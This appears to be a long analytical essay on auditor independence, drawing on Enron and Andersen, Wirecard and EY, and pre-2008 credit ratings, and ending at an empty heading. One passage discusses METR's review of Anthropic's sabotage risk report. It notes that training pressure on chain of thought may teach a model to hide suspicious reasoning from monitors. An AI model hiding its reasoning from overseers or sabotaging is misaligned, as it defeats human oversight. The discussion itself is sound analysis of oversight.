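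Fourteen senior Andersen partners met on February 5, 2001, to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an email written the next day, they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, the amounts Enron kept off its balance sheet, and whether Enron had properly disclosed its dealings with LJM. They also discussed the profits Enron recorded by estimating the market value of its contracts, a practice the email likened to "intelligent gambling". They decided to keep the client because Andersen seemed to have the right people and processes to manage the risk. A week after the email, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, an Andersen partner told Enron's audit committee that the firm had reviewed the disclosures and would sign off on the accounts.

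Andersen's Professional Standards Group, a central unit that advised audit teams on difficult accounting questions, was one of the safeguards that should have managed the risk. According to CNN/Money (2002), Carl Bass, a partner in the group, complained in December 1999 that Enron was using one derivative to hedge another, which he thought the accounting rules did not allow. In 2000 he questioned a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to record on a video-on-demand venture with the rental chain Blockbuster. The Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999* reported that he also raised concerns about the Raptors.

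Enron's executives complained about Bass, and in March 2001 Andersen removed him from Enron matters. An Andersen executive's handwritten note, quoted in Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed*, reads: "Client sees need to replace Carl." The directors interviewed by the Senate said they knew nothing about it.

Bass's removal suggests that the inequality in the previous section understates a client's power, because its s covers only the risk that the client dismisses the audit firm. Enron got one partner moved without the publicity and disruption of dismissing Andersen, and the rest of Andersen's staff could see what had happened to him. An individual auditor's s can therefore be high even when the firm's is low.

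The sequence also resembles the gradual slide that Moore and colleagues described. In 1999 Duncan accepted practices he thought were close to the limit. Later his team let Enron combine the results of the four Raptors to hide losses in some of them, which Andersen's own experts considered a "black and white" violation of the accounting rules, according to the Department of Justice. In the autumn of 2001 the team destroyed documents. But Moore and colleagues wrote after Enron, and the case may have shaped their account, so the resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems. Bass's emails also count against a purely unconscious explanation, since the team had the objections in writing.

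### The restatement

On October 16, 2001, Enron announced a $544 million after-tax charge related to LJM2 and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity, the value left for its owners after debts. The equity reduction came from a method of accounting for the Raptors that Andersen had recommended and later decided was wrong. In November, Enron restated its accounts for 1997 to 2001 because of Chewco and LJM1.

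Powers and colleagues give the total effect of the November restatement on each year. The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy, which regulates accountants in the state, gives the part that came from adding Chewco and JEDI to Enron's accounts. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Net income first reported | Total reduction | Part due to Chewco and JEDI | Increase in reported debt |
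|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 28 | 711 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 133 | 561 |
| 1999 | 893 | 248 | 153 | 685 |
| 2000 | 979 | 99 | 91 | 628 |

Over the four years, Enron overstated its net income by $508 million, or about 19% of what it first reported. Chewco and JEDI account for $405 million of this and for all the added debt.

Andersen said that Enron had withheld vital information about Chewco. The Department of Justice, which had no reason to make excuses for Andersen, also referred to suspected fraud by Enron in connection with Chewco. If Andersen's claim is right, Enron deceived its auditor about the transaction that accounted for about four-fifths of the restated income, and better-paid or more independent auditors might have missed it too.

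The $1.2 billion error is different because Andersen itself had recommended the accounting method. Andersen may have honestly misjudged a complicated transaction, or it may have made the mistake because it was convenient. The decision to combine the Raptors is the clearest sign of capture, because the audit team approved something that its own firm's experts rejected.

Powers and colleagues concluded that Andersen had failed to meet its professional responsibilities and to bring its concerns about Enron's internal controls to the board, according to CNN/Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). Andersen (2002) dismissed their report as "nothing more than a self-review" that shifted blame away from Enron's leadership. This objection had some merit, because Herbert Winokur, one of the inquiry's three members, had chaired the board's finance committee when it approved LJM2, and the inquiry had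 only limited access to Andersen's working papers. The Senate subcommittee's findings are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because it put much of the blame on Enron's directors and still found that Andersen had repeatedly gone along with accounting that worried its own staff.

### The shredding

In June 2001 Andersen paid a record $7 million fine to settle an SEC case over its audits of another client, Waste Management. The settlement included an order against future violations of securities law, so another failure could bring a heavier penalty. On October 9, as the problems at Enron were becoming clear, Andersen lawyer Nancy Temple wrote in her notes that an SEC investigation was "highly probable" and that a restatement would probably lead to a charge that Andersen had violated the order.

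Andersen had a policy of keeping only the papers that supported its final audit opinion and destroying drafts, notes and other material. Staff had largely ignored it. According to the Department of Justice, the firm now started to insist on it:

- On October 10 Michael Odom, a partner in Houston, urged staff to follow the policy. He said that if they destroyed something in the normal course and someone sued the next day, "that's great".
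- On October 12 Temple suggested that Odom remind the Enron team about the policy, although the policy itself prohibited destroying related documents when litigation was threatened.
- On October 19 Andersen received a copy of a letter in which the SEC asked Enron for information.
- On October 23 Duncan told the whole team to comply. Staff shredded documents on site, sent more to the main office for shredding, and deleted tens of thousands of emails and other files.
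- On November 9, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena, Duncan's assistant told the team to stop.

This is the prosecution's version, but people at Andersen confirmed a central part of it. At a House hearing in January 2002 (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Destruction of Enron-Related Documents by Andersen Personnel*, 2002), Dorsey Baskin of Andersen testified that Duncan had organised the destruction of thousands of documents shortly after October 23, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). Andersen fired Duncan, and in April he pleaded guilty to obstructing the SEC's investigation.

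The Waste Management order complicates the case for tougher penalties. Before an audit, a higher liability, L, should make an auditor more careful. By October 2001, however, the errors were already in Enron's published accounts. The higher L gave Andersen a stronger reason to destroy evidence and so lower q, the chance that someone would prove what it had done. Penalties for bad audits therefore work better when destroying the evidence is also risky. Congress addressed this in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made it a new crime to destroy documents in relation to a federal matter, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

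### The conviction and its reversal

Prosecutors charged Andersen in March 2002 with corruptly persuading its employees to destroy documents, but did not charge it over its Enron audits. The jury deliberated for seven days, then said it was deadlocked. The judge told it to keep deliberating, and three days later it found Andersen guilty. The court fined the firm $500,000 and put it on probation for five years.

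The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction on May 31, 2005. The Court found two faults in the judge's instructions to the jury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Jury Instructions* (2005). First, the judge had told jurors that they could convict Andersen even if it honestly believed that its conduct was lawful. The law punished anyone who "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuaded others to destroy documents, and the Court read those words as covering only people who were conscious of doing wrong. Second, the instructions let jurors convict without connecting the shredding to any particular official proceeding.

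Legal experts told the New York Times that the Court's ruling left open whether Andersen had acted with criminal intent. A criminal law that requires conscious wrongdoing cannot punish the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues describe, however severe its penalties.

### A test of reputation

The ruling came too late to save Andersen. Federal rules barred convicted felons from auditing listed companies, so the firm gave up its licences on August 31, 2002, and it had lost most of its clients by the time the Court ruled.

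In DeAngelo's terms, Andersen lost its whole collateral bond. That risk did not stop the audit team from accepting the Raptors, and the February meeting makes it hard to argue that senior partners had not heard about the problem.

Andersen's collapse is also a poor measure of how much clients care about audit quality. Companies need an auditor that will still be in business next year, so once prosecutors had charged Andersen, even clients that were happy with its audits had good reason to leave. The departures therefore reflect both a loss of trust and a fear that the firm would lose its right to practice, and we can't tell how much each contributed from the number of clients that left or from the firm's collapse.

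Andersen's settlement over its Waste Management audits was public by June 2001, and by July the SEC had accused a lead Andersen partner over the audit of Sunbeam. Andersen was still a $10 billion business. Its reputation may have suffered, but it went under only after a third scandal that included document shredding and a criminal conviction. An auditor watching these events might reasonably have concluded that a firm could usually survive a bad audit but not obstruction.

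### Whether consulting was the cause

The Congressional Research Service (2002) said an important question was whether Andersen's extensive consulting for Enron had compromised its independence as an auditor. Consulting could have compromised it in two ways, and the difference between them affects which rules would help.

First, consulting made Enron a more valuable client. The client rent, V, can't be calculated from the fees because nobody outside the firm knows how much profit Andersen made on each kind of work. But if both kinds were equally profitable, consulting would have roughly doubled V, since Enron's total fees in 2000 were slightly more than twice its audit fees. In the earlier worked example, that would raise V from 50 to 104, and the minimum chance of exposure at which the auditor reports would rise from 10% to about 18%.

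Banning consulting would bring that figure back down to 10%. But if the actual chance of exposure was 5%, the auditor would conceal the error with or without consulting. Although these numbers are invented, a ban might also have failed to change Andersen's behavior. The audit alone, worth $25 million a year, would have made Enron a very important client, and Enron could have asked Andersen to remove Bass even if it bought no consulting.

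Second, Andersen was reviewing its own work. This problem depends on what the auditor sold rather than how much it earned. The $5.7 million that Andersen billed for advice on Chewco and the LJM partnerships was trivial for a firm of its size. But an auditor who rejects a structure that her colleagues helped design has to tell them they were wrong, and the client may bring a claim against the firm as well as take its business elsewhere. The evidence for this second effect seems stronger than for the first, because the advice and the worst accounting concerned the same transactions.

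Even so, one company isn't enough to establish how much either effect mattered. Enron had aggressive managers, a passive board and unusually complicated transactions, any of which might have led to a failed audit without consulting. Comparing many companies would help, but companies that buy a lot of consulting may have more complicated businesses, where errors are more common anyway. Consulting and errors could then be linked even if consulting had no influence on auditors. Finding no link wouldn't rule out harm either, because advice from an auditor who knows the business well could prevent some errors while dependence on fees lets others through.

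### Banning some services and capping others

The Senate subcommittee recommended in July 2002 that regulators prohibit outside auditors from providing internal auditing or consulting to companies they audit. Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed that month, is narrower. It bars the auditor of a listed company from selling that company certain services, including internal audit, bookkeeping and the design of financial information systems. Other services, such as tax work, remain legal if the company's audit committee approves them in advance.

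The European Union also bans a list of services, and adds a cap on an auditor's other fees from a client, set at a fixed percentage of its audit fees. Banning particular services mainly prevents auditors from reviewing their own work, while the cap limits how much consulting can add to V.

Section 201 would have ended Enron's integrated audit. A cap on consulting fees would have reduced them if it had been set below 108% of the audit fee, their level in 2000. But a cap alone would have done little about the advice on Chewco and LJM. Even if Andersen had billed the full $5.7 million for that advice in one year, that would have been only 23% of the 2000 audit fee. A cap tied to the audit fee also rises with that fee, so a company can buy more consulting from its auditor by paying more for the audit.

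Auditors normally discuss transactions with the client before approving them, and neither rule prevents this. Andersen could have given Enron much of its advice on the Raptors as answers to accounting questions.

How well section 201 has worked is hard to tell because much else changed at the same time, including the creation of a public inspector of audit firms under the same Act. The rise in auditors' share of fraud detections that Dyck and colleagues found therefore does not prove that the ban worked. Under the ban, the company still pays the audit fee and can still complain about an auditor it dislikes. And if Enron did hide the truth about Chewco, limiting consulting would not have given Andersen the missing facts.

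## Evidence supplied by the audited company: EY and Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company in the DAX 30, Germany's leading share index. According to the *Fast Track Peer Review Report* by ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, Wirecard announced on June 22, 2020, that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing. EY had audited Wirecard for years without exposing the problem. EY's difficulty was that most of what it knew about Wirecard's most profitable business came from Wirecard, whereas Andersen had helped design the Enron transactions that it later had to judge.

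### Where the money was supposed to be

Wirecard processed card payments for merchants. It said it referred some of them to partner companies, called third-party acquirers, which handled the payments for a commission. Wirecard recorded the merchants' full fees as revenue and the commission as a cost, so each partner owed it the difference. By 2014 these partners accounted for half of Wirecard's revenue and about three-quarters of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Those figures come from Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021), which a team led by the accountant Martin Wambach wrote for an inquiry by the Bundestag, Germany's parliament.

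Wirecard had also promised to cover any losses the partners suffered, for example when a merchant had to return a payment. It said it backed this promise with cash in escrow accounts that a trustee managed. According to KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), the partners supposedly paid about €1 billion into these accounts between 2016 and 2018. They paid only €85 million into accounts at Wirecard's own bank, where KPMG could check the statements.

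Escrow accounts are useful to a company that invents revenue. Suppose it makes up €100 in fees, less €40 in commission, and records that a partner owes it €60. Nobody will ever pay this debt, and if the company does the same each year, the unpaid debts grow until an auditor objects. But if a trustee states in writing that the €60 has arrived in an escrow account, the company can record the debt as cash. It can also explain why it never spends the cash by saying that the money is there to protect the partner.

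Wirecard's accounts fit this pattern. KPMG noted that the escrow deposits grew roughly in line with the revenue from the partners. Rödl & Partner found that the partners had not drawn on the deposits, so it was hard to see why Wirecard needed to keep adding to them.

### How a bank confirmation works

An auditor verifies a bank balance by asking the bank. Because banks normally keep their customers' affairs secret, the company signs a letter allowing the bank to answer. The auditor sends the request itself, to an address it has found independently, and the bank checks its own records and replies directly to the auditor. If the company handles the correspondence at any stage, it can change the figures, supply a false address or write the reply itself.

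If the account is in a trustee's name, the trustee has to authorise the bank's reply, and the auditor also needs proof that the trustee holds the money for the company. A letter from the trustee can help with that proof, but it can't show that the money exists.

For 2016 to 2018, KPMG received confirmations of the escrow balances only from the trustee, not from the bank, and it received no bank statements. Wirecard said this was because the trustee had ended the relationship in late 2019 and no longer answered inquiries. KPMG also saw no evidence that Wirecard had ever checked whether the trustee was reliable, and Wirecard did not have the trustee's annual accounts.

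This does not quite prove that EY had no bank confirmations for those years, but EY gave KPMG other documents and had every reason to hand over a bank's letter if it had one. A website called Unfolding Values claims that EY relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee, and that the Singapore bank OCBC received no request from EY between 2016 and 2018. The website is a weak source for such a serious claim. According to Fortune (2020), however, OCBC said that neither Wirecard nor its trustee had ever held an escrow account there. If so, a single letter to OCBC could have exposed the fraud.

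Wirecard maintained that the trustee's confirmation was enough. In *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), the company listed balance confirmations from partners and trustees among its evidence, and said that this evidence verified the partner revenue by the standards of an annual audit. KPMG agreed that a forensic investigation requires more than an audit does. But writing to a bank to confirm a balance is ordinary audit work, and this balance was easily large enough to justify the effort.

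### Doubts that EY left unresolved

EY's files show that its auditors had suspicions early. For the 2014 accounts, they asked a group of customers to confirm debts of €11.3 million and received replies covering only 10% of that amount. Rödl & Partner found that the auditors accepted internal notes from Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer, for the rest. Three large partners did confirm their debts, which totaled €128.4 million, and their figures matched Wirecard's exactly. One of them, PayEasy, appeared to have paid €23 million on December 30, 2014, but the money came from another company. An auditor wrote in the file that the payer was an unknown third party and recorded no further work on it.

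PayEasy brought in about 13% of Wirecard's revenue that year, and EY's forensic specialists tried to confirm that it existed. In March 2015 a colleague in the Philippines visited the address Wirecard had supplied and learned that PayEasy had moved out. Its website did not work and its telephone was always busy. The Philippine companies regulator still had PayEasy on its register but could not say whether it was active, and its latest document on the company was from 2011.

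On March 13, the same day the colleague reported the regulator's answer, a person identifying herself as PayEasy's financial controller emailed Marsalek an explanation of the gaps in the register. Marsalek forwarded it to Burkhard Ley, the chief financial officer, who sent it on to EY, all within 31 minutes. Rödl & Partner infer that EY had taken its questions to Wirecard's management, and they found no sign that EY checked where the email came from. The forensic file ends with a note that there were no objections.

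A more serious warning came from within EY. Wirecard had bought a group of Indian companies known as Hermes, and had agreed to pay the seller a further €110 million depending on their results. In early summer 2016, EY's German auditors learned that a partner at EY India was making four allegations:

- Senior managers at Wirecard owned part of the seller, so they would receive some of the extra payment themselves.
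- Hermes was inventing revenue in order to trigger that payment.
- Stephan von Erffa, Wirecard's head of accounting, had given the instructions.
- Hermes's finance chief had asked the EY partner what "personal compensation" would secure approval of the revenue.

A second partner at EY India supported this account. Ley offered to disclose his personal finances, then withdrew the offer four days later. On the day he withdrew it, Wirecard's management board hired EY's forensic specialists to investigate, under the name Project Ring. The specialists were therefore working for the managers whose conduct was in question, and they spent months asking for documents that arrived late or not at all.

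By March 16, 2017, the auditors had told Ley that some revenue for 2015 and 2016 lacked adequate support. On March 29 they warned the supervisory board, which oversees a German company's managers, that they would qualify their opinion unless Wirecard quickly answered more than 20 questions. Wirecard planned to present its results on April 6. On April 3 Markus Braun, the chief executive, told the auditors that the whistleblowing came mainly from personal dislike between two people. On April 4 the forensic specialists reported signs that someone had deliberately inflated Hermes's profit. They had not yet done the interviews and email searches they needed to judge the other three allegations. EY issued a clean opinion on the group's accounts on April 5.

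The main change that week was that the managers had given their own explanations, in conversation and in writing. In its planning papers for this audit, EY ranked evidence from the company below evidence from outsiders and called for other evidence to back up managers' statements. Yet von Erffa was one of the people who signed a statement that management owned no part of the seller. The auditors also counted their own estimate of Hermes's revenue as meaningful support, although it differed from the reported figure by 46%.

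### Journalists, BaFin and KPMG

Outsiders also raised doubts. Short sellers attacked Wirecard in the Zatarra reports in 2016, and EY took these into account in April 2017 when it left its risk rating for Wirecard at "moderate". According to Ciferi, a blog on auditing, a member of Wirecard's legal team in Singapore took thousands of internal emails to the *Financial Times* in October 2018. The newspaper began publishing allegations about the Singapore accounts on January 30, 2019, and EY did extra work on them during its audit of the 2018 accounts.

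Ciferi writes that BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, responded by investigating the newspaper for market manipulation instead of investigating Wirecard. In the study by Dyck and colleagues, the media and short sellers each exposed more frauds than auditors did. A regulator that targets them therefore lowers q, the chance that someone exposes a concealment. This can happen even if the auditor is honest, because the auditor loses a source of warnings.

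In April 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that just three partners had supplied 95% of Wirecard's 2016 earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. That December it questioned how Wirecard counted its cash, and mentioned €334 million in trustee accounts. By then Wirecard's supervisory board had hired KPMG to examine the allegations.

KPMG worked on the case for six months and could not say whether the partner revenue existed. Its report describes partners who would not cooperate, managers who kept postponing interviews, and documents that arrived months late and almost always as electronic copies. Wirecard said it had no formal minutes of its meetings with partners in 2016 and 2017. EY then sent KPMG minutes of those meetings on April 23, 2020, four days before KPMG finished its report. KPMG did not check whether documents that arrived in the final days were authentic.

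Wirecard announced in *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of false accounting. This was misleading, because KPMG had also not found enough evidence that the revenue was real. A company can easily produce both results by withholding documents. EY had seen a draft the day before, according to ZDNet's *Auditor warned Wirecard KPMG report needed 'context' ahead of accounts scandal*, which relies on the *Financial Times*. EY warned Wirecard that KPMG could not account for about half of its revenue and all of its operating profit, and that a lack of "context" might lead people to misinterpret the report. An auditor may properly discuss such a problem with its client, but EY's warning about "context" sounds more like advice on public relations.

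Wirecard had appointed a new trustee, and in March 2020 EY received letters, apparently from two banks, confirming that the escrow money belonged to Wirecard companies. KPMG's report identified the test that mattered, which was to get replies directly from the offices in each bank that normally handle such requests. KPMG could not get those replies in time because of the pandemic, so it declined to say whether the letters were reliable.

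The Philippine banks eventually told EY that account statements it had seen earlier were fake, Fortune reported. On June 18, according to BTW Media, Wirecard disclosed that EY could not obtain sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion in trust accounts and that there were signs of false confirmations. Four days later, Wirecard's board said the money probably did not exist. The company became insolvent the same month.

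### Deception, carelessness or pressure

EY called the case "an elaborate and sophisticated fraud" involving people in several countries and institutions, and said that even very robust audit procedures may miss such a fraud. There is good evidence of deception. The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022) reported that von Erffa admitted forging papers about a €50 million payment that had supposedly come from an escrow account. The papers went to both KPMG and EY, though he denied any part in the wider fraud. Outsiders also supported the story. KPMG's investigators spoke to representatives of two partners in March 2020, and their accounts largely matched what the investigators already knew. KPMG also received more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019, and its unfinished analysis had raised no significant doubts that they were genuine.

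But von Erffa forged those papers in early 2020, after EY had signed the accounts for 2014 to 2018, so they cannot explain why EY signed those accounts. Forgery also works best on an auditor who accepts documents from the company. In 2015 and 2017, EY accepted forwarded emails and the managers' word as sufficient evidence, so deceiving it did not require a good forgery.

Carelessness is also an incomplete explanation. Rödl & Partner credit the auditors with a very good understanding of how important the partner business was. The auditors took the unusual step of bringing forensic specialists into an ordinary audit, and the serious one of threatening a qualified opinion. They asked sensible questions but then accepted poor answers. According to Payments Industry Intelligence's *Damning report into EY audit of Wirecard fraud released*, Rödl & Partner also list warning signs that should have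 prompted more work, such as high and rising profit margins in a business that added less value than Wirecard's core operations.

The best evidence of client pressure comes from the week before the 2017 opinion. The auditors faced a fixed publication date, managers who delayed, and a client that would have been furious about a qualified opinion. In terms of the inequality, an adverse report carried a substantial s, while q seemed low because the evidence was abroad and held by people who would not talk. By June 2020, everyone was asking about the escrow accounts, so an auditor who approved them would almost certainly be caught. The inequality would predict EY's refusal to sign, but an honest auditor who had just heard from the banks would also have refused.

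There is some evidence that familiarity dulled EY's scepticism. In March 2016, ten experienced auditors wrote or approved a memo on how to account for the partner business, and five of them had signed the previous year's version. For those five, rejecting the method would have meant admitting an earlier mistake, as in the gradual slide that Moore and colleagues describe. EY also reused some internal notes from 2014 as evidence that customers would pay their debts. But EY was already accepting weak evidence in the earliest audit that Wambach's team studied closely, so the files can't show that its standards declined.

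Consulting explains less here than it did at Enron, because the worst gaps in the evidence did not concern structures that EY had designed and sold. EY did have interests besides the audit, since Wirecard had given EY India some consulting work and the management board hired EY's own specialists for Project Ring.

EY seems to have been both a victim of fraud and a poor auditor. The files support the claim that it failed to follow up its own doubts, but the claim that it did so to keep the client is plausible but unproven. The review of the files was also limited. Wambach's team had about a month, worked on EY's computers, and treated any work not in the audit files as not done. It did not judge any audit as a whole, and it acknowledged that other documents might exist. Rödl & Partner and KPMG are also accounting firms, so neither was a complete outsider to EY's business.

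### What happened to EY

Wambach's findings were damaging to EY. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report* quoted Lisa Paus, a Green member of parliament, who found it hard to imagine that courts would not see gross negligence. EY replied that it had been the victim of an elaborate fraud. The finance minister was also blamed, as the title of Insurance Journal's *EY and Germany's Finance Minister Blamed for Oversight Failings in Wirecard Collapse* (2021) indicates. Chancellor Angela Merkel had to testify, and said that Wirecard had received no special treatment. Germany later changed its caps on auditors' liability and shortened the time an auditor may stay with a client.

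The German audit regulator, Apas, filed a criminal complaint against EY, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EY's Wirecard Audits Faulted by German Parliament Investigator*. Apas also investigated EY for several years. In its final review, published in April 2024, it found "grave" and "repeated" violations of professional duties in EY's audit work and quality control, PYMNTS reported, citing the *Financial Times*. EY said it would not challenge the decision in court, but that this did not mean it agreed with the findings.

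According to BTW Media, the Munich Regional Court declared Wirecard's accounts for 2017 and 2018 void because they materially overstated the company's assets. The court did not have to decide whether particular bank confirmations were forged. Its ruling does not establish that the auditor was negligent.

Schirp & Partner, a law firm arguing on behalf of investors, makes an argument against EY that would hold even if the forgeries were perfect. It says that Wirecard should have listed the escrow money under "other assets" and not as cash, and that EY should at least have drawn attention to this in its report. Investors look closely at how much cash a company has, and Wirecard couldn't freely spend money that it had pledged as security. EY could have seen this from the terms of the escrow arrangement, without a letter from a bank.

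### An independent auditor with the wrong evidence

An independent auditor is more willing to report problems, but it still has to discover them. Suppose the auditor in the earlier example, which exposed 40% of problems, becomes perfectly independent and reports everything it discovers. If the company hides or forges enough evidence to cut the chance of discovery to 10%, the auditor will expose only 10% of problems, fewer than it did before it was independent.

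The inequality in the second section applies only after an auditor has found an error, so it doesn't cover this failure. Liability and inspection may still help indirectly, because an auditor who fears them has a reason to write to the bank. But they help only if someone outside the company, such as a bank, knows the answer and has no reason to lie.

For AI developers such a source is often hard to find. In 2025 Anthropic argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, carried a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, agreed with this conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but it criticised parts of the reasoning and thought that Anthropic was too confident in some of its tests.

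METR had already measured the abilities of these models itself. For other matters it depended on Anthropic, which shared an uncensored version of its report, an internal review and written answers to questions. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown. To look for misrepresentations, it also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That employee's account did not differ substantially from the company's.

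One of Anthropic's answers to METR turned out to be unreliable. METR had asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Developers check this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and a model that loses reward for writing down suspicious thoughts may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first said the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised its report.

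The correction speaks well of both organisations, and nothing suggests that Anthropic tried to deceive METR. But METR's question led to a correction because Anthropic went back and checked, then reported an inconvenient answer. When Wirecard's managers were asked about PayEasy, they forwarded an email. METR acknowledged when it announced the review that it had to assume for many claims that Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that its current practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game them.

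Some evidence could come from outside the audited company. A company that rents out computing power could tell an auditor how much a developer had used, much as a bank confirms a balance. Testers can also share findings with each other. METR spoke to Apollo Research, which had examined an early version of Opus 4, but only after Anthropic gave permission. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to training processes, records of how a developer allocates its computing power, and interviews with staff. That is far more than most AI auditors get today, but the developer would still keep the records.

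## Competition for the seller's business: credit ratings before 2008

In July 2007 Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two largest credit rating agencies, downgraded hundreds of securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. On a single day in January 2008, S&P downgraded, or warned that it might downgrade, more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 related products. These figures come from *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Many of the securities had been rated AAA, the highest grade. In the Wirecard case, EY struggled to get evidence from anyone but the company it was auditing. The rating agencies had a further problem because a seller could ask several of them what grade they would give and then hire the one that offered the best.

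### How a pool of mortgages became AAA securities

To create mortgage securities, a bank bought thousands of home loans from a lender, pooled them, and sold investors claims on the borrowers' payments. It divided those claims into layers called tranches. If borrowers defaulted, the bottom tranche took the losses until it was worth nothing, then the tranche above it, and so on. In a $100 million pool with an $80 million top tranche, investors in that tranche lose nothing until losses on the loans pass $20 million. A security backed by risky loans can therefore be safe if the tranches below it are large enough, and the rating agencies decided how large they had to be.

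The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, traced one deal in detail. In 2006 Citigroup bought loans from the lender New Century and turned them into about $946 million of securities. The table groups the tranches by S&P rating. The spread is the interest investors received on top of a benchmark rate, which was 5.32% when the deal began.

| Rating | Amount ($ million) | Share of deal | Spread | Typical buyers |
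|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 737.0 | 78% | 0.04–0.24% | Fannie Mae, banks, investment funds |
| AA+ to A- | 141.1 | 15% | 0.29–0.46% | Investment funds, banks, CDOs |
| BBB+ to BBB- | 30.2 | 3% | 0.70–1.50% | Mostly CDOs |
| BB+ and BB | 24.6 | 3% | 2.50% | CDOs, an asset manager |
| Unrated | 13.3 | 1% | None | Citigroup and Capmark |

Whoever holds the bottom tranche keeps what is left of the borrowers' payments after the other investors are paid. Citigroup kept part of that tranche, so it gained if the other tranches paid less interest. The AAA tranches paid an average spread of about 0.07%, and the tranche rated BBB paid 0.80%. At those rates, moving $50 million from BBB to AAA would save about $365,000 a year in interest, and the seller would make more money from the same loans.

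The lower tranches could be hard to sell, so banks pooled them in collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which the Commission describes as a new source of demand for these tranches. The banks cut each CDO into tranches too, and the agencies rated most of the resulting notes AAA.

This second round of pooling works only if the securities don't all fail together. Suppose two securities each have a 10% chance of default, and a senior note backed by both loses money only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the note has a 1% chance of losing money. If both securities depend entirely on national house prices and always default together, the chance is 10%. An agency could judge each security correctly and still underestimate the senior note's risk tenfold by assuming independent defaults.

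### Buyers who needed a rating

Regulators had created part of the demand for ratings. American banks had to hold five times as much capital against a BBB security as against one rated AAA or AA, and ten times as much against a BB security. The SEC restricted money market funds largely to securities with a top short-term grade from two officially recognised agencies, and the Department of Labor limited pension funds to securities rated A or higher. A federal law also allowed banks and other financial institutions to invest in mortgage securities with a high rating from at least one agency. Lewis Ranieri, a banker who helped build the mortgage securities market, told the Commission that this law put the rating agencies "in the business forevermore".

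These rules weakened the penalty for bad ratings. A buyer who distrusted the agencies still needed their grades to buy the security or to hold little capital against it. In the inequality, this lowers R, the business that an agency loses elsewhere when people discover that it misjudged or concealed something. The rules also gave some buyers a reason to prefer generous ratings. A bank could earn slightly more from a risky security rated AAA than from a truly safe one, while holding the same small amount of capital. Lucas (2023) argues in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* that regulatory use of ratings rewards inflated ratings in this way.

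Many investors could not have checked the ratings anyway. Jerome Fons, a former managing director at Moody's, said loan-by-loan data was generally not available to them. But buyers could notice that they did not understand what they owned. Arnold Cattani, the chairman of a small bank in Bakersfield, California, asked his chief financial officer what would happen to the bank's mortgage securities if a borrower in Des Moines defaulted. The officer couldn't answer, so Cattani told him to sell all the securities.

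### How the seller came to pay

Rating agencies originally charged the investors who used their ratings. This became difficult once subscribers could easily copy and share them. The agencies switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, as photocopiers were spreading. Charging issuers gave everyone free access to ratings but made the agencies depend on companies that wanted high ones. By 2008, S&P was charging corporate issuers up to 0.0425% of the amount of a typical bond, with a minimum of $67,500.

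Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this gap to test whether charging issuers affected ratings, by comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's before S&P began charging issuers. Afterwards, S&P's rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the economy can't easily explain this, because it should have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

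S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. That lowered a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. The increase appeared only in bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if S&P had become more accommodating to issuers.

However, higher ratings are not always less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) starts from the idea that a contract with the issuer gives the agency better access to private information. It found that the agencies' ratings became relatively more accurate and timely predictors of default once issuers paid. When an issuer-paid agency was the more optimistic of the two, the company also tended to earn more in later years. On this reading, S&P's ratings rose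 because it had learned good news that outsiders didn't have. Both studies found that payment raised ratings, but they explain the increase differently. If the second explanation is right, ending issuer fees might leave the agency with less information.

Going back to charging investors would not guarantee unbiased ratings either, because an investor who already owns a bond does not want it downgraded. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards the client's position, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors.

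Issuers had paid for ratings for more than thirty years before the crisis, so the fees alone can't explain the failures of 2007. In 2009, the economists Skreta and Veldkamp proposed that securities had become more complex, which made shopping for ratings worthwhile for sellers.

### Honest estimates and inflated ratings

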